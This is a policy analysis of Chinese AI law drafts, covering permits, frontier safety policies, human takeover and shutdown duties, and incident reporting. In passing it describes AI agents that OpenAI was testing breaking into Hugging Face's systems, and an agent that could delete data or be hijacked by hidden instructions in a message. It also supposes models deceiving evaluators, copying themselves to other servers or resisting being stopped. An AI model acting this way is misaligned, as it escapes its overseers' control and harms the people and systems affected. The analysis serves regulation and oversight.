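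The claim about judging applications is the weakest. Most of the conditions in Article 25 concern the company: its staff, management systems, premises and money. The article requires technical safeguards, but it sets no pass mark for the security assessment and doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A well-organised company could meet most of the conditions even if its model was dangerous, so Version 1.0 would be better at keeping out careless companies than at stopping dangerous models.

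The most obvious objection is delay. The company couldn't use the ten weeks to prepare, because Article 71 counts designing algorithms and labelling training data as research and development, which Article 24 forbids without a permit. Ten weeks may be short compared with the time it takes to build a frontier model, but each later improvement that changed the risks would require another application.

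Companies also complain about duplicated compliance. The developer of a medical model might need a permit, a national security review, an ethics review, the existing generative AI assessment and any approvals that apply to medical products. The Model Law requires the regulator to set clear deadlines for its procedures, but doesn't combine them. *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Wang Yi, 2026) argues that scattered rules already produce both gaps and repeated supervision, and proposes a dedicated AI law to fix this. A new law will help only if it removes or merges some of the old procedures.

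These costs would be hardest on small firms, because specialists in four fields would take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Alibaba's. Wang Yi notes that critics make a similar complaint about the European Union's strict risk tiers. The Model Law's supporters could reply that few small firms would build products on the negative list, and that Article 56 provides for supervised trials with reduced liability. Zhi Zhenfeng, who opposes a comprehensive law for now, told Legal Daily that he also supports such trials. A start-up building a listed product would still need the staff and money before it could begin.

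Vague criteria make all of this worse, because companies can't tell what they must do to get a permit. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, called for a clear minimum level of safety, so that an overly broad view of security wouldn't harm innovation. The Model Law does require the regulator to publish the negative list six months before the law takes effect and to explain each refusal. Some vagueness is also hard to avoid in a new field. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily that trying to write perfect rules at an early stage is unrealistic and could stifle the technology. That is a good reason to let the regulator update the criteria, but companies still need to know which ones apply when they seek a permit.

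The Scholars' Draft addresses several of these objections by setting tiers of duties without requiring a permit for the top tier. Wang and colleagues describe it as flexible and the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, though several of them are credited on version 3.0 of the Model Law. Under the Scholars' Draft, a company whose product becomes critical AI would have to register within seven working days of official notice, but it could keep working while officials considered the filing.

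The drawback of the tiers is that nobody outside the company has to approve a model before release. If a hospital scheduling tool is unreliable, the regulator can order changes and patients can go back to the old system. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that gives expert help with pathogens, an inspection a few months later is too late. The tiers therefore deal well with delay but poorly with irreversible harm, and preventing such harm was the best reason for having permits.

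Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang Draft is also meant to address companies' complaints. It could let a company submit one report to several regulators, which would save money with almost no loss of safety. It could also replace checks before launch with checks afterwards, which would be fine for most products but would bring back the problem of irreversible harm for the most capable models.

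Chinese regulators have made concessions to industry before. The internet regulator's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, was highly restrictive and covered development as well as services. Three months later, seven government bodies issued final rules that gave much more weight to innovation (Kawashima 2025, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*). An official AI law with a broad permit system might well be softened in the same way.

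### Frontier safety policies

For the most capable models, Zhang and colleagues instead propose that China require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, the developer names dangerous capabilities, explains how it will test for them, and commits to safety measures it will take if a model crosses a threshold.

For example, a developer might set a risk threshold at the ability to guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen. It would first decide which test results count as crossing the threshold, then repeat the tests at set intervals during development. If a model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to follow its plan, perhaps by securing the model's weights better, limiting access or postponing release. The developer could proceed without these measures if the model stayed below the threshold.

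Holden Karnofsky calls these "if-then commitments" and argues that people can agree on them even if they disagree about how soon the dangers will arrive. A sceptic who thinks no model will pass the pathogen test for decades should expect the safeguards to cost very little, although the company still has to pay for the tests.

The proposal's safeguards depend on measured abilities. This avoids one weakness of the Model Law's permit, under which officials have to guess before training begins what a model will be able to do. Zhang and colleagues add that the policies fit the first two phases of China's emergency response system, prevention and early warning, so regulators could build on an existing framework.

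The worry is that companies would set their own thresholds and judge their own test results. All the obstacles Zhou Hui identified would apply, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to interpret a borderline result in its own favor. Companies also have a mixed record of publishing such policies voluntarily. Twelve companies worldwide had done so by December 2025, but eight of the twenty that promised to at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 had not, including three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

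A developer can change a published policy when following it becomes expensive. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make such commitments a legal duty. They are probably right that a voluntary promise is too easy to abandon, but a law that only required companies to have a policy would let them set very high thresholds. Regulators would need to set minimum thresholds and check the test results, or appoint someone independent to do so.

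Either expert draft could accommodate a requirement for a frontier safety policy. Under the Model Law, national regulations could make such a policy part of the risk management system that Article 43 requires, or a condition for a permit. Under the Scholars' Draft, regulators could make it part of the assessments of general AI, but they would first have to close the exemptions for research and free open-source models. Zhu Yue of Tongji University, who co-wrote the proposal, is also listed as an author of version 3.0 of the Model Law.

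## Human intervention

A law that requires human control of AI could be asking for four different things. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan:

- **Approval:** a loan officer confirms each decision before it takes effect.
- **Takeover:** an employee who is watching the system can step in while it runs and decide cases by hand.
- **Shutdown:** the company that built the system can restrict it or switch it off.
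- **Review:** a rejected applicant can ask for a person to look at the case again.

A company can provide one of these without the others. For example, it might have an off switch to stop a system that is approving thousands of fraudulent loans but no procedure for reviewing a rejected applicant's case, or the reverse.

A provision's title doesn't reliably indicate what kind of human intervention it requires. Article 9 of the Scholars' Draft is titled "Principle of Human Intervention". In CSET's translation, it requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to "set up human supervision and audit mechanisms", but it doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an AI system.

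### Principles and enforceable duties

The broadest provision is Article 4 of version 1.0 of the Model Law: "Ensure that humans can continuously supervise and control AI", in DigiChina's translation. It applies to research, development, provision and use. But the general fines in Article 61 apply only to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so the regulator couldn't fine a company for breaking Article 4 alone. Officials might still use the principle to interpret the more specific duties, and a company that broke it and then had a major safety incident could lose its permit.

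Article 82 of the Scholars' Draft allows penalties for any violation of the law by a developer, provider or user. But Article 9 requires supervision mechanisms only "in accordance with law", so a regulator would probably have to cite a more specific rule to show that a company had violated Article 9.

The more specific provisions fall on different parties:

| Kind of intervention | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
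|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | Certain users, such as government bodies, courts, doctors and employers |
| Takeover | Providers on the negative list | Developers and providers of critical AI, who must help users supervise it |
| Shutdown | Developers, if they find that a problem arose during development | Providers, when users break the law; developers and providers of critical AI may also interrupt it |
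| Review | None, though providers must explain decisions | Providers |

### Approving individual decisions

The Scholars' Draft requires approval only in particular settings. Under Articles 69, 70 and 72, government bodies, courts and medical services may use an AI decision only as a "reference", so a person must make the decision. Article 37 forbids employers to punish or dismiss workers "based solely on AI". Article 71 requires news organisations to have a system for reviewing and approving what they publish with AI, but doesn't expressly require a person to approve it.

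All these duties fall on users. A hospital that uses a language model has to make sure that a doctor decides, but the company that trains the model doesn't have to build an approval step into it, even if it expects hospitals to use it.

The doctor may not really be making the decision, because people who see hundreds of mostly correct suggestions tend to stop checking them. The draft sets no minimum time or effort for a decision, and it would be hard to distinguish an official who accepts every recommendation after a glance from one who considers each and agrees.

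Users may have some duty to check AI output even without a new statute. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) derive this duty from the general duty to avoid endangering other people. They would hold professional users whose work carries high risks to a stricter duty, including managing risks and controlling the quality of the data they enter.

### Taking over a running system

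Article 50 of the Model Law contains the clearest duty to allow human takeover. It requires providers of products on the negative list to ensure that humans can intervene or take over "at any time" while the product operates automatically. Providers that breach this duty can be fined. Article 25 supports the duty by requiring permit applicants to have specialists in human supervision.

In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI read the two articles as requiring human control through oversight and technical means, even when AI operates autonomously. He took them, together with the rules on foundation models, as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts increasingly shared worries about advanced AI. His reading fits the wording, but both articles apply only to AI on the negative list, and Article 50 applies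 only to providers. A company that used a powerful agent only in its own laboratory, without offering it to anyone, would have no specific duty to ensure that humans could take over.

Article 55 of the Scholars' Draft requires developers and providers of critical AI to give users suitable means of interacting with the system, so that users can carry out "effective manual supervision". This is weaker than a takeover duty, because a person can supervise a system through a screen that has no controls. But the supervision must be effective, a standard that Article 50 of the Model Law lacks. Article 39 also requires providers to offer training if their products involve people's significant rights and interests. Without practice, a supervisor may not manage to take over in an emergency.

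Version 3.0 of the Model Law may have changed the takeover duty. Its definition of a user, which Liu and Ma quote, is almost the same as in version 1.0, so some of the older text has survived. In their summary, Zhou and colleagues mention rights for end users but no duty of human control.

It is not known whether the Zhejiang Draft has provisions on human control. According to *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (Red Star News, 2026), the drafters cut it from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters, over five rounds of revision. In that interview, Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University attributed AI risk to a possible mismatch between 能, 智 and 事 (roughly ability, intelligence and task), and said that simply restricting AI was not the answer. A law built on that idea might require more human control for some tasks than for others.

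### Restricting a system or shutting it down

Shutdown is the subject of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States, but neither Chinese draft has an article devoted to it. The nearest is Article 34 of the Model Law, which applies to all developers and providers, whether or not they need a permit. It works in stages:

1. A provider finds a security flaw, or an incident occurs, and it tells the developer.
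2. The developer evaluates the problem immediately.
3. If the problem arose during research and development, the developer warns the other providers, and must "suspend or take down" the product or service until it has solved the problem.
4. The other providers take their own measures to control the risk.

A developer that ignored this duty could be fined. But the developer also decides whether the fault arose during development, and therefore whether its own product must be taken down. It has a commercial reason to blame the customer's use of the model instead. If the regulator disagrees, it can order a suspension under Article 54, but it would need to know enough about the model to do so.

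Permanent withdrawal is slower because Article 48 requires a provider to publish its plan 30 working days before it ends a service. The draft has no explicit exception for emergencies, but a provider that discovered a serious danger would presumably suspend the service first and give notice while it was offline.

Under Article 56 of the Scholars' Draft, developers and providers of critical AI "may" interrupt its operation in an emergency. After an incident, they must take "appropriate remedial measures", which could include an interruption, but whether to interrupt is mostly their choice. Article 47 is stricter about illegal content, requiring a provider that discovers it to act promptly, for example by stopping the system from generating it. Article 46 also requires providers to act against users who break the law, with measures ranging from a warning to cutting off their access.

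A good reason not to make shutdown automatic is that switching off a system that helps run a power grid or a hospital could do more damage than the fault. Human takeover is safer there because a person can keep the service going. This argument is much weaker for a general model that is helping someone attack a power grid, but Article 56 gives developers the same choice in both cases.

### Asking for a person to review a decision

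The right to human review in Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft gives individuals a more direct remedy than the other kinds of intervention. It applies if an AI product may significantly affect their rights and interests. They can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision that AI alone has made, and ask the provider to make it again "with the participation of human beings". Under Article 40, the provider must have a convenient way of handling such requests. If it refuses one, it must give reasons, and the person can then sue.

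The right has two weaknesses. It covers only decisions made by AI alone, so a company could avoid it by having an employee click to confirm each one. The duty may also fall on the wrong company. If a bank buys its loan system from a software firm, the software firm is the provider under the draft's definitions and the bank appears to be a user. A loan applicant would then have to ask the software firm to redo a decision that only the bank can change.

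Article 36 of the Model Law is narrower. People can demand an explanation of how the AI reaches its decisions and complain if the explanation is unreasonable. The provider must respond, but it doesn't have to assign a person to the case or reconsider the result.

The Supreme People's Court has already told judges to protect people's rights to know about automated decisions and to have a choice. This instruction is in the general part of its September guidance, reproduced in *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (Mondaq, 2026). The right to have a person redo a decision would be more specific.

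### General AI and value alignment

Only the Scholars' Draft has a separate article on highly general AI. Besides the regular assessments, Article 77 requires developers of such AI to "ensure safety and trustworthiness through value alignment and other technical means" and to make it more transparent and explainable.

To comply, a developer would first have to decide how the model should behave. It would then train the model to behave that way, for instance by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. Finally, it would test whether the model still behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and when users try to make it misbehave. The article doesn't prescribe any of these steps or set a pass mark for the tests.

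It also doesn't specify whose values count. Article 3 mentions human dignity, freedom and well-being, while the existing rules for public AI services require models to uphold core socialist values. A company that already trains its chatbot to refuse politically forbidden requests might claim to have aligned it. Researchers who worry about loss of control would want other evidence, for example that the model doesn't deceive its operators or try to avoid correction, because a model that refuses forbidden requests could still do either.

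"Ensure" sets a demanding standard here, since no known method guarantees that a model will behave as intended. A regulator would probably have to accept reasonable effort, and Article 41 supports this reading by tying safety measures to cost and the state of technology.

People need a way to stop a model because its training may have failed to align it, and stopping it will be more reliable if the model doesn't resist. Article 77 doesn't require developers to test whether models resist being stopped.

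Version 1.0 of the Model Law doesn't mention alignment. The closest provision is Article 33, which requires companies to make sure that an AI system's safety and stable operation conform to "predetermined goals" throughout the system's life. The fines in Article 61 don't apply to violations of Article 33.

### An agent that acts too fast to check

If an AI agent handling a company's payments sends 5,000 of them in ten minutes, a person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 42 hours to check them.

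Neither draft requires anyone to approve ordinary commercial payments. If a government office used the agent to decide on welfare benefits, the Scholars' Draft would require an official to make each decision. The office would lose most of the time saved by using the agent, so its staff would be under pressure to approve cases in bulk, which the draft doesn't clearly forbid.

If the regulator had put payment agents on the Model Law's negative list, the provider would need a way for people to take over at any time. A stop button would seem to meet this requirement, but if nobody noticed a problem for ten minutes, the agent would already have sent every payment. To make takeover useful, the provider would have to slow the agent down, hold large or irreversible payments until a person had seen them, or pause the agent automatically when its behaviour changed. The draft requires none of these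 measures, though it does require an automatic log, which would help people work out afterwards what went wrong.

The Scholars' Draft could do better if the agent counted as critical AI. A regulator could then argue that the provider must change the design, because nobody can effectively supervise 500 payments a minute by hand. But most business agents wouldn't count as critical, so regulators could rarely make this argument.

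Courts may give providers a reason to add such limits anyway. Under the court's guidance, judges deciding whether a company was at fault are to consider how autonomous the AI was, what the company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) summarises the approach as matching liability to control. A payment company that left out a spending limit that was cheap to add would have a weak defence, but the court would consider this only after somebody had lost money.

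### Weights that nobody can recall

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people download them, and a researcher then finds that the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks.

Article 34 of the Model Law would require the developer to take the product down and warn other providers. The developer could delete the download page and stop hosting the model, but copies already downloaded would remain. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and may be able to remove its safeguards, so alignment wouldn't solve the problem. The open-source exemption in the Scholars' Draft might free the developer from any duty to act.

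Human takeover would still work for some copies of a downloaded model. A company that built a listed product on the model would control its own servers and could stop the product at any time, so Article 50 of the Model Law would make sense for that company. The article wouldn't help with a criminal who ran the model on a private computer.

Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, discussing the court's guidance, defended leniency towards open-source developers, arguing that openness helps the technology develop and that these developers give their work away and cannot control what happens to it next (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*). This is a fair reason not to hold a developer liable for everything a stranger does with its model. But the loss of control is foreseeable, and the developer chooses when it happens. Effective human intervention for such a model has to come before publication,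 when someone can still decide not to release the weights. Neither draft's human control provisions require anyone to make that decision.

### Response times, tests and proof

None of the control provisions sets how quickly a system must respond to an intervention. "At any time" only describes when a person must be able to intervene, so a provider could claim that a stop function complies even if it takes an hour to reach every running copy of an agent. Article 50 also does not specify whether the person who can intervene must work for the provider or may be a customer.

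Neither draft expressly requires companies to test the stop function. Article 62 of the Scholars' Draft requires regulators to organise emergency drills for providers of critical AI, and regulators could test the function in those drills. A serious test would include cases where the agent had started other programs or was in the middle of a task, because a command that stops the main program may leave others running.

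The Model Law goes further on proof. Article 50 requires providers of AI on the negative list to keep technical documents proving that they meet the special requirements for such AI, including human takeover. But it doesn't specify what counts as proof, so officials might disagree about whether a diagram showing a stop button is enough or records of repeated trials are needed.

Neither draft requires anyone outside the company to confirm that a problem is fixed before operation resumes. Article 56 of the Scholars' Draft requires companies to resume operation promptly once they have removed the risk, and Article 34 of the Model Law lets a developer restore a product once the problem is solved.

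## Reporting and handling safety incidents

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its email. If a researcher finds that a stranger could take over the agent by sending it a message with hidden instructions, the agent has a vulnerability, a weakness that may not have hurt anyone yet. If the agent misreads a request and starts deleting the company's archive, but an employee notices in time and stops it, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the archive is lost, it is an incident. If an employee tells the agent to send customers fake invoices, the agent may be working as its developer intended, and the problem is misuse by a user.

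The deleted archive is a realistic example. In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments quickly adopted an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In March, China's computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or core production data, according to Zhang and colleagues. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database had warned that misleading instructions, configuration faults or a malicious takeover could make the agent take unauthorised actions.

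A law needs to treat incidents and vulnerabilities differently. Users should hear at once about an incident that is still harming them, but publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft both have rules on vulnerabilities and incidents, but neither defines a security incident or mentions near misses.

### The Model Law's chain of duties

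Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation, all developers and providers must monitor risks and fix security flaws as soon as they find them. Article 33 requires them to keep records that let them trace the cause of an accident quickly and accurately. It also encourages outsiders to tell companies about vulnerabilities. The company must fix the flaw, disclose it "appropriately" and help users protect themselves, following any applicable vulnerability regulations. Only companies seeking a permit must have an emergency response mechanism.

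Article 34 divides the work after an incident. The developer must act immediately and notify the providers that offer its AI. The providers must also act immediately, tell their users "in a timely manner" and report to the government body in charge. Their report must include:

- how the incident happened and how far its effects reached
- what the provider has done, and what users can do to limit the damage
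- how to contact the provider.

If a provider's measures effectively prevent actual harm to users, it doesn't have to tell them about the incident, although the National AI Office can overrule a decision not to tell them. The provider must still report the incident to the government.

The draft sets no severity threshold, so a provider would have to report a small leak of customer data as well as an attack on a power grid. It also sets no fixed reporting deadline, because Article 34 leaves the details to "relevant national regulations".

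These contents would suit a data breach better than the failure of a powerful model. The report would have to cover what happened and how to limit the damage, but not which version of the model was involved, why its safeguards failed or whether other copies might behave the same way. The developer is best placed to answer those questions, and Article 34 requires it to evaluate the problem. But if it finds a fault in its own work, it has to tell other providers but not the government.

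Officials could still get the information, because Article 54 lets them summon the company, demand an explanation and require a professional audit. But they would first have to know about the incident, and a company has little reason to disclose one that nobody outside has noticed. The whistleblower protection in version 3.0 might help, because employees often know about problems that their managers would rather keep quiet. Zhou and colleagues don't specify in their summary which disclosures the protection covers, and version 3.0 may also have changed the incident duties.

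Version 1.0 does not require a final report, or any record of the lessons learned, after a provider has dealt with an incident. The provider must keep its risk management records for at least three years, so an inspector could reconstruct some of what happened.

### The Scholars' Draft's chain of duties

Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft, in CSET's translation, requires developers as well as providers to deal with any AI security incident immediately and to report "major" incidents "promptly" to the main oversight department. The draft does not set a deadline in hours or days or specify what a report must contain. It leaves both to rules that State Council departments would write later.

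Those departments would also decide what counts as major. Article 63 requires them to prepare an emergency plan that grades incidents by degree of harm and scope of impact. These criteria are sensible for most incidents, but an incident that did little damage could get a low grade even if it revealed a very dangerous ability.

Article 41 requires companies to inspect their open-source frameworks, basic software and hardware, and deployment environments regularly for weaknesses. They must also monitor for attacks in real time and keep logs of both development and the finished service. Most of these duties concern the infrastructure around a model, so a company could inspect all its servers and still miss an agent that was hiding its mistakes.

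Developers and providers of critical AI face stricter rules. They must have an emergency plan and start it immediately after any incident. They must then gather information on the risk, take remedial measures and report promptly to the oversight department, even if the incident isn't major. Article 55 requires them to tell users about any security risk they find, even if it hasn't caused harm. Providers of ordinary AI must inform users about potential risks in general, but nobody has a specific duty to tell users that an incident has happened.

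Article 46 sets a separate rule for misuse. A provider that discovers users doing something unlawful with its service must act against them, keep records and report to the oversight department. The article has no severity threshold, so a provider would have to report a student who used a chatbot to forge a bus pass, but not a minor incident in which the chatbot itself went wrong. A popular service could send officials thousands of reports about petty offences, making the few about dangerous misuse hard to find.

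Developers could also be unsure where to report an incident, because the "main oversight department" is many departments, divided by field. If a general language model gives dangerous help to users in several industries, its developer might have to report to several departments or guess which one should receive the report.

| Draft | Who reports, and what | Recipient | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
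| Model Law 1.0 | Providers: any security incident | Government body in charge | None fixed | Course and scope, measures taken, advice for users, contact details |
| Scholars' Draft, all AI | Developers and providers: major incidents | Main oversight department | "Promptly" | Left to later rules |
| Scholars' Draft, critical AI | Developers and providers: any incident | Main oversight department | "Promptly" | None listed |
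| Scholars' Draft, misuse | Providers: users' unlawful activities | Main oversight department | None fixed | None listed |
| Zhejiang Draft | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Sun Xiaoxia's comments to Red Star News about the Zhejiang Draft concerned assessment, not incidents. The draft would require an assessment of whether a particular version of a system suits its task and setting, and another when the system or the task changes. An incident would be an obvious reason to repeat the assessment. The draft would also grade systems on qualities including traceability and the conditions for human takeover, so companies might at least have to show that they could investigate a failure.

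### What companies must already report

The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. As first issued, they divide incidents into four grades: ordinary, relatively major, major and particularly major. Network operators, including any company that runs a service over a network, must report incidents in the top three grades.

If an incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator must tell its supervising department and the police within one hour. Most private companies have four hours to tell the internet regulator in their province. The first report covers what happened, the effects, the measures taken and, if known, the probable cause. The company must complete a final report within 30 days after dealing with the incident. These rules are much more exact than either expert draft, and AI companies that run online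 services already have to follow them.

The AI provisions that have been in the Cybersecurity Law since 1 January 2026 add little on incidents. They don't specify which AI failures a company must report, or how soon, and the monitoring and oversight they call for are mainly tasks for the state. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the provisions provide a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy, reliable and controllable, which may be true of AI policy in general.

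Zhang and colleagues point out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". They take this as a sign that officials are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. The plan is part of a well-established system in which the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which are prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. However, AI's inclusion in the list doesn't establish whom a developer should contact when a test goes wrong.

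In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued more practical emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, which apply the same four phases to AI companies. A provider should prepare before an emergency, monitor its model's inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly when something goes wrong and assess its own response afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they cover both tampering with models and attacks that use AI. Because they are guidance, a company that ignores them doesn't necessarily break the law.

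Under the AI standard GB/T 45654-2025, providers should have ways to respond rapidly to emergencies. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 that include a system for managing vulnerabilities. Companies have plenty of advice on handling incidents, but their legal duty to report them still comes mainly from rules about networks.

### Failures that a network security rule can miss

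A cybersecurity reporting rule covers damage to networks, computer systems and their data. It works well when a criminal steals a chatbot's customer records or knocks the service offline. It would probably also cover an agent that deleted a company's production data, if the loss was large enough to reach a reportable grade.

An AI system can do serious harm without a security breach, data leak or outage. For example, a chatbot might persuade a patient to stop taking an essential medicine, or a model might give a user expert help in making a pathogen. Helping make a pathogen could be the most serious incident a frontier developer ever has, but a grading system based on outages, leaked records and financial losses might not register it.

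Some harm also builds up too slowly to look like an event. A lending system may wrongly reject applicants from one province for two years before anyone compares the results. Such an incident has no clear start, so it is hard to say when a deadline measured in hours should begin.

Test results are another gap in incident reporting. If a model deceives its evaluators or tries to copy itself to another server inside a sealed test environment, a regulator would want to know, but the developer may have no cybersecurity incident to report because the model hasn't damaged anyone's network. The theft of a model's weights is easier to classify because the thief has taken data. Its severity grade could still be misleading, since the danger depends on what the model can do, not on how many customer records the thief took.

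Other laws will cover some of these cases, for example through rules on medical products or illegal content. The TC260 guidelines also go beyond ordinary network security to include AI-generated attacks and hidden backdoors in models. But their ten categories come from GB/T 20986-2023, a general standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, so they may fit unfamiliar AI failures badly.

The expert drafts could handle such cases better because the word *anquan* covers safety as well as security. Under either draft, a regulator could treat the chatbot's medical advice as an AI security incident without finding a damaged network. Defining the term would make this much more certain, since a company that wanted to avoid reporting could otherwise argue that it has its usual cybersecurity meaning.

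### How much companies should have to report

The safety argument for making companies report everything is that they know far more than regulators about how their models behave. Many problems also appear only after people start using a system, because pre-release tests can't cover every hospital, office and factory where someone might use it.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a reporting system in the United States, drawing on experience from medicine, transport and digital security. They warn that if reporting duties are broad or vague, companies may comply superficially or send so many poor reports that officials can't find the important ones. They recommend starting with compulsory reports for a narrow, well-defined group of severe events, and leaving less serious harm to voluntary reports.

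Gailmard and colleagues list what an incident reporting system must specify: which events count, what the report contains, who sends it, when it is due, who may see it, and what penalties and protections apply. Version 1.0 of the Model Law specifies what a report contains and who sends it, but its reporting trigger is so broad that it risks the flood of reports they fear. The Scholars' Draft has a narrower trigger for most incidents, which is closer to their advice, but it leaves the definition of "major" and the report's contents to later rules.

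Leaving the details of incident reporting to ministry rules may be reasonable, because officials can change a deadline or the required contents of a report much more easily in a rule than in a statute, and they will need to as AI systems change. But the statute should at least specify who must report and what kinds of harm count. Otherwise companies wouldn't know how to prepare, and a ministry could reduce the duty to almost nothing without asking the legislature.

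Reporting systems in other industries collect near misses because the same mistake may cause an accident next time. The case for collecting them is stronger for frontier models, since the worst accidents could be irreversible and nobody should wait for one to learn from it. But near misses are harder to define than accidents. During testing, a developer deliberately provokes its model into misbehaving, perhaps thousands of times a day, so a rule that treated every bad answer as a near miss would produce a huge number of useless reports.

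A workable rule would have to specify a few kinds of near miss, such as an agent that reaches a system outside its test environment or a model that keeps working after an order to stop. Few developers train the most capable models, so compulsory reports of such events shouldn't overwhelm a regulator. Voluntary reporting would be less reliable for this group because the official who receives a report may also have the power to suspend the model, which could discourage a company from reporting.

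Some protection for companies that report honestly would help. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for the causes of a failure without trying to punish the people involved, because staff are then more willing to describe what happened. The Model Law gives companies a small incentive to report by requiring regulators to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company notified them. Reckless companies should still face consequences, so the protection would have to cover only the act of reporting, not the conduct that preceded it.

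### The Commission's call for disclosure

At the National Development and Reform Commission's press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng called on AI developers and operators to strengthen their risk management and to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which is more openness than either draft requires. *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), gives this account of his remarks. It also cites Bloomberg's view that the government is trying to find a balance while recognising that AI could escape control or help attackers.

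The reports are unclear about who should receive the information. In the Chinese version by Phoenix (2026), *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, companies should disclose it on their own initiative, which could mean telling a regulator, customers or everyone. In Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, Wang calls for public transparency. The difference matters most for vulnerabilities, because publishing an unfixed flaw may give criminals instructions, while reporting it to a regulator gives officials time to warn those at risk.

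None of these reports mentions a deadline, a severity threshold or a form for the disclosure. They also don't describe disclosure as a duty already in force, and the remark is probably best read as a sign of what the government wants from future rules. An official bill that followed the remark closely would be broader than the Scholars' Draft, which requires reports to the government mainly about incidents and misuse. It would also close the Model Law's gap by including developers.

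*国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (Eastmoney, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world this year, and that a large model developed in China had recently helped respond to an international emergency, which he didn't name. He wanted countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses.

Later that month, the National Data Administration invited comments on proposals about data for AI. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則* (2026), AI companies should set up an emergency response mechanism and a channel for users' complaints, and deal with problems promptly. A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable measures could argue for less liability on those grounds. As etnet describes it, the text includes no duty to report incidents to the government, so it does little to put Wang's call for disclosure into practice.

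### If the Hugging Face break-in had started in China

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose instead that a developer in Hangzhou had been running the test and its agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, the developer would have had to contain the problem immediately and notify the agents' providers, but the agents had no providers because nobody was offering them to customers yet. The developer probably wouldn't have had to report the incident to the government, since that duty falls on providers. If it already sold other AI products, a regulator might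 argue that it was a provider anyway, but the developer could reply that the incident had nothing to do with those products.

The platform might have had to report the attack, because the Model Law counts companies that give technical support to AI services as providers, and a platform that hosts models arguably gives such support. It would have reported to the government body in charge, with no fixed deadline. But it could only have described an attack by someone unknown, and the company that could explain the attack had no clear duty to report it.

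The Scholars' Draft would cover this case better, because Article 43 applies to developers. If the incident was major, the Hangzhou company would have had to report it promptly to the main oversight department. Phoenix, citing the Associated Press, calls the real break-in a "major security incident", and a Chinese regulator might well agree. The company could still dispute that label, because the draft gives no figures for harm or scope. The dispute wouldn't matter if the regulator had already classed the model as critical AI, since Article 56 would then require a report of any incident.

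The company's best defence would be the draft's loosely worded exemption for scientific research. The company could argue that the law didn't apply because it was studying an unreleased model in a controlled test. Exempting a test that damaged someone else's systems would be strange. The draft could avoid this by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects outsiders.

The existing cybersecurity measures would mainly bind the platform. If the damage reached the second grade, the platform would have to tell the provincial internet regulator within four hours or, if it was critical infrastructure, its supervising department and the police within one hour. The Hangzhou developer's own network might have been running normally throughout, so the measures probably wouldn't require the developer to report. An unlawful intrusion could also lead to a police investigation, but that isn't a substitute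 for a duty on the developer to explain what its agents did.

The TC260 guidelines fit this case more closely because they cover attacks that use AI, but they aren't binding and are addressed to companies offering generative AI services. Wang's remarks would clearly favour disclosure, but the company could wait because no rule backs them. It is not known whether the Zhejiang Draft would have required a report. However, its scale for a system's power to act has a top level for autonomous execution, and agents like these would probably belong there.

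| Text | Would the developer have had to report? | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 | Probably not, unless it counted as a provider | Government body in charge | No fixed deadline |
| Scholars' Draft | Yes, if the incident was major or the AI critical, and the research exemption didn't apply | Main oversight department | "Promptly" |
| Zhejiang Draft | Not known | Not known | Not known |
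| Cybersecurity reporting measures | Doubtful; the platform probably would | Provincial internet regulator | Four hours, for most companies |

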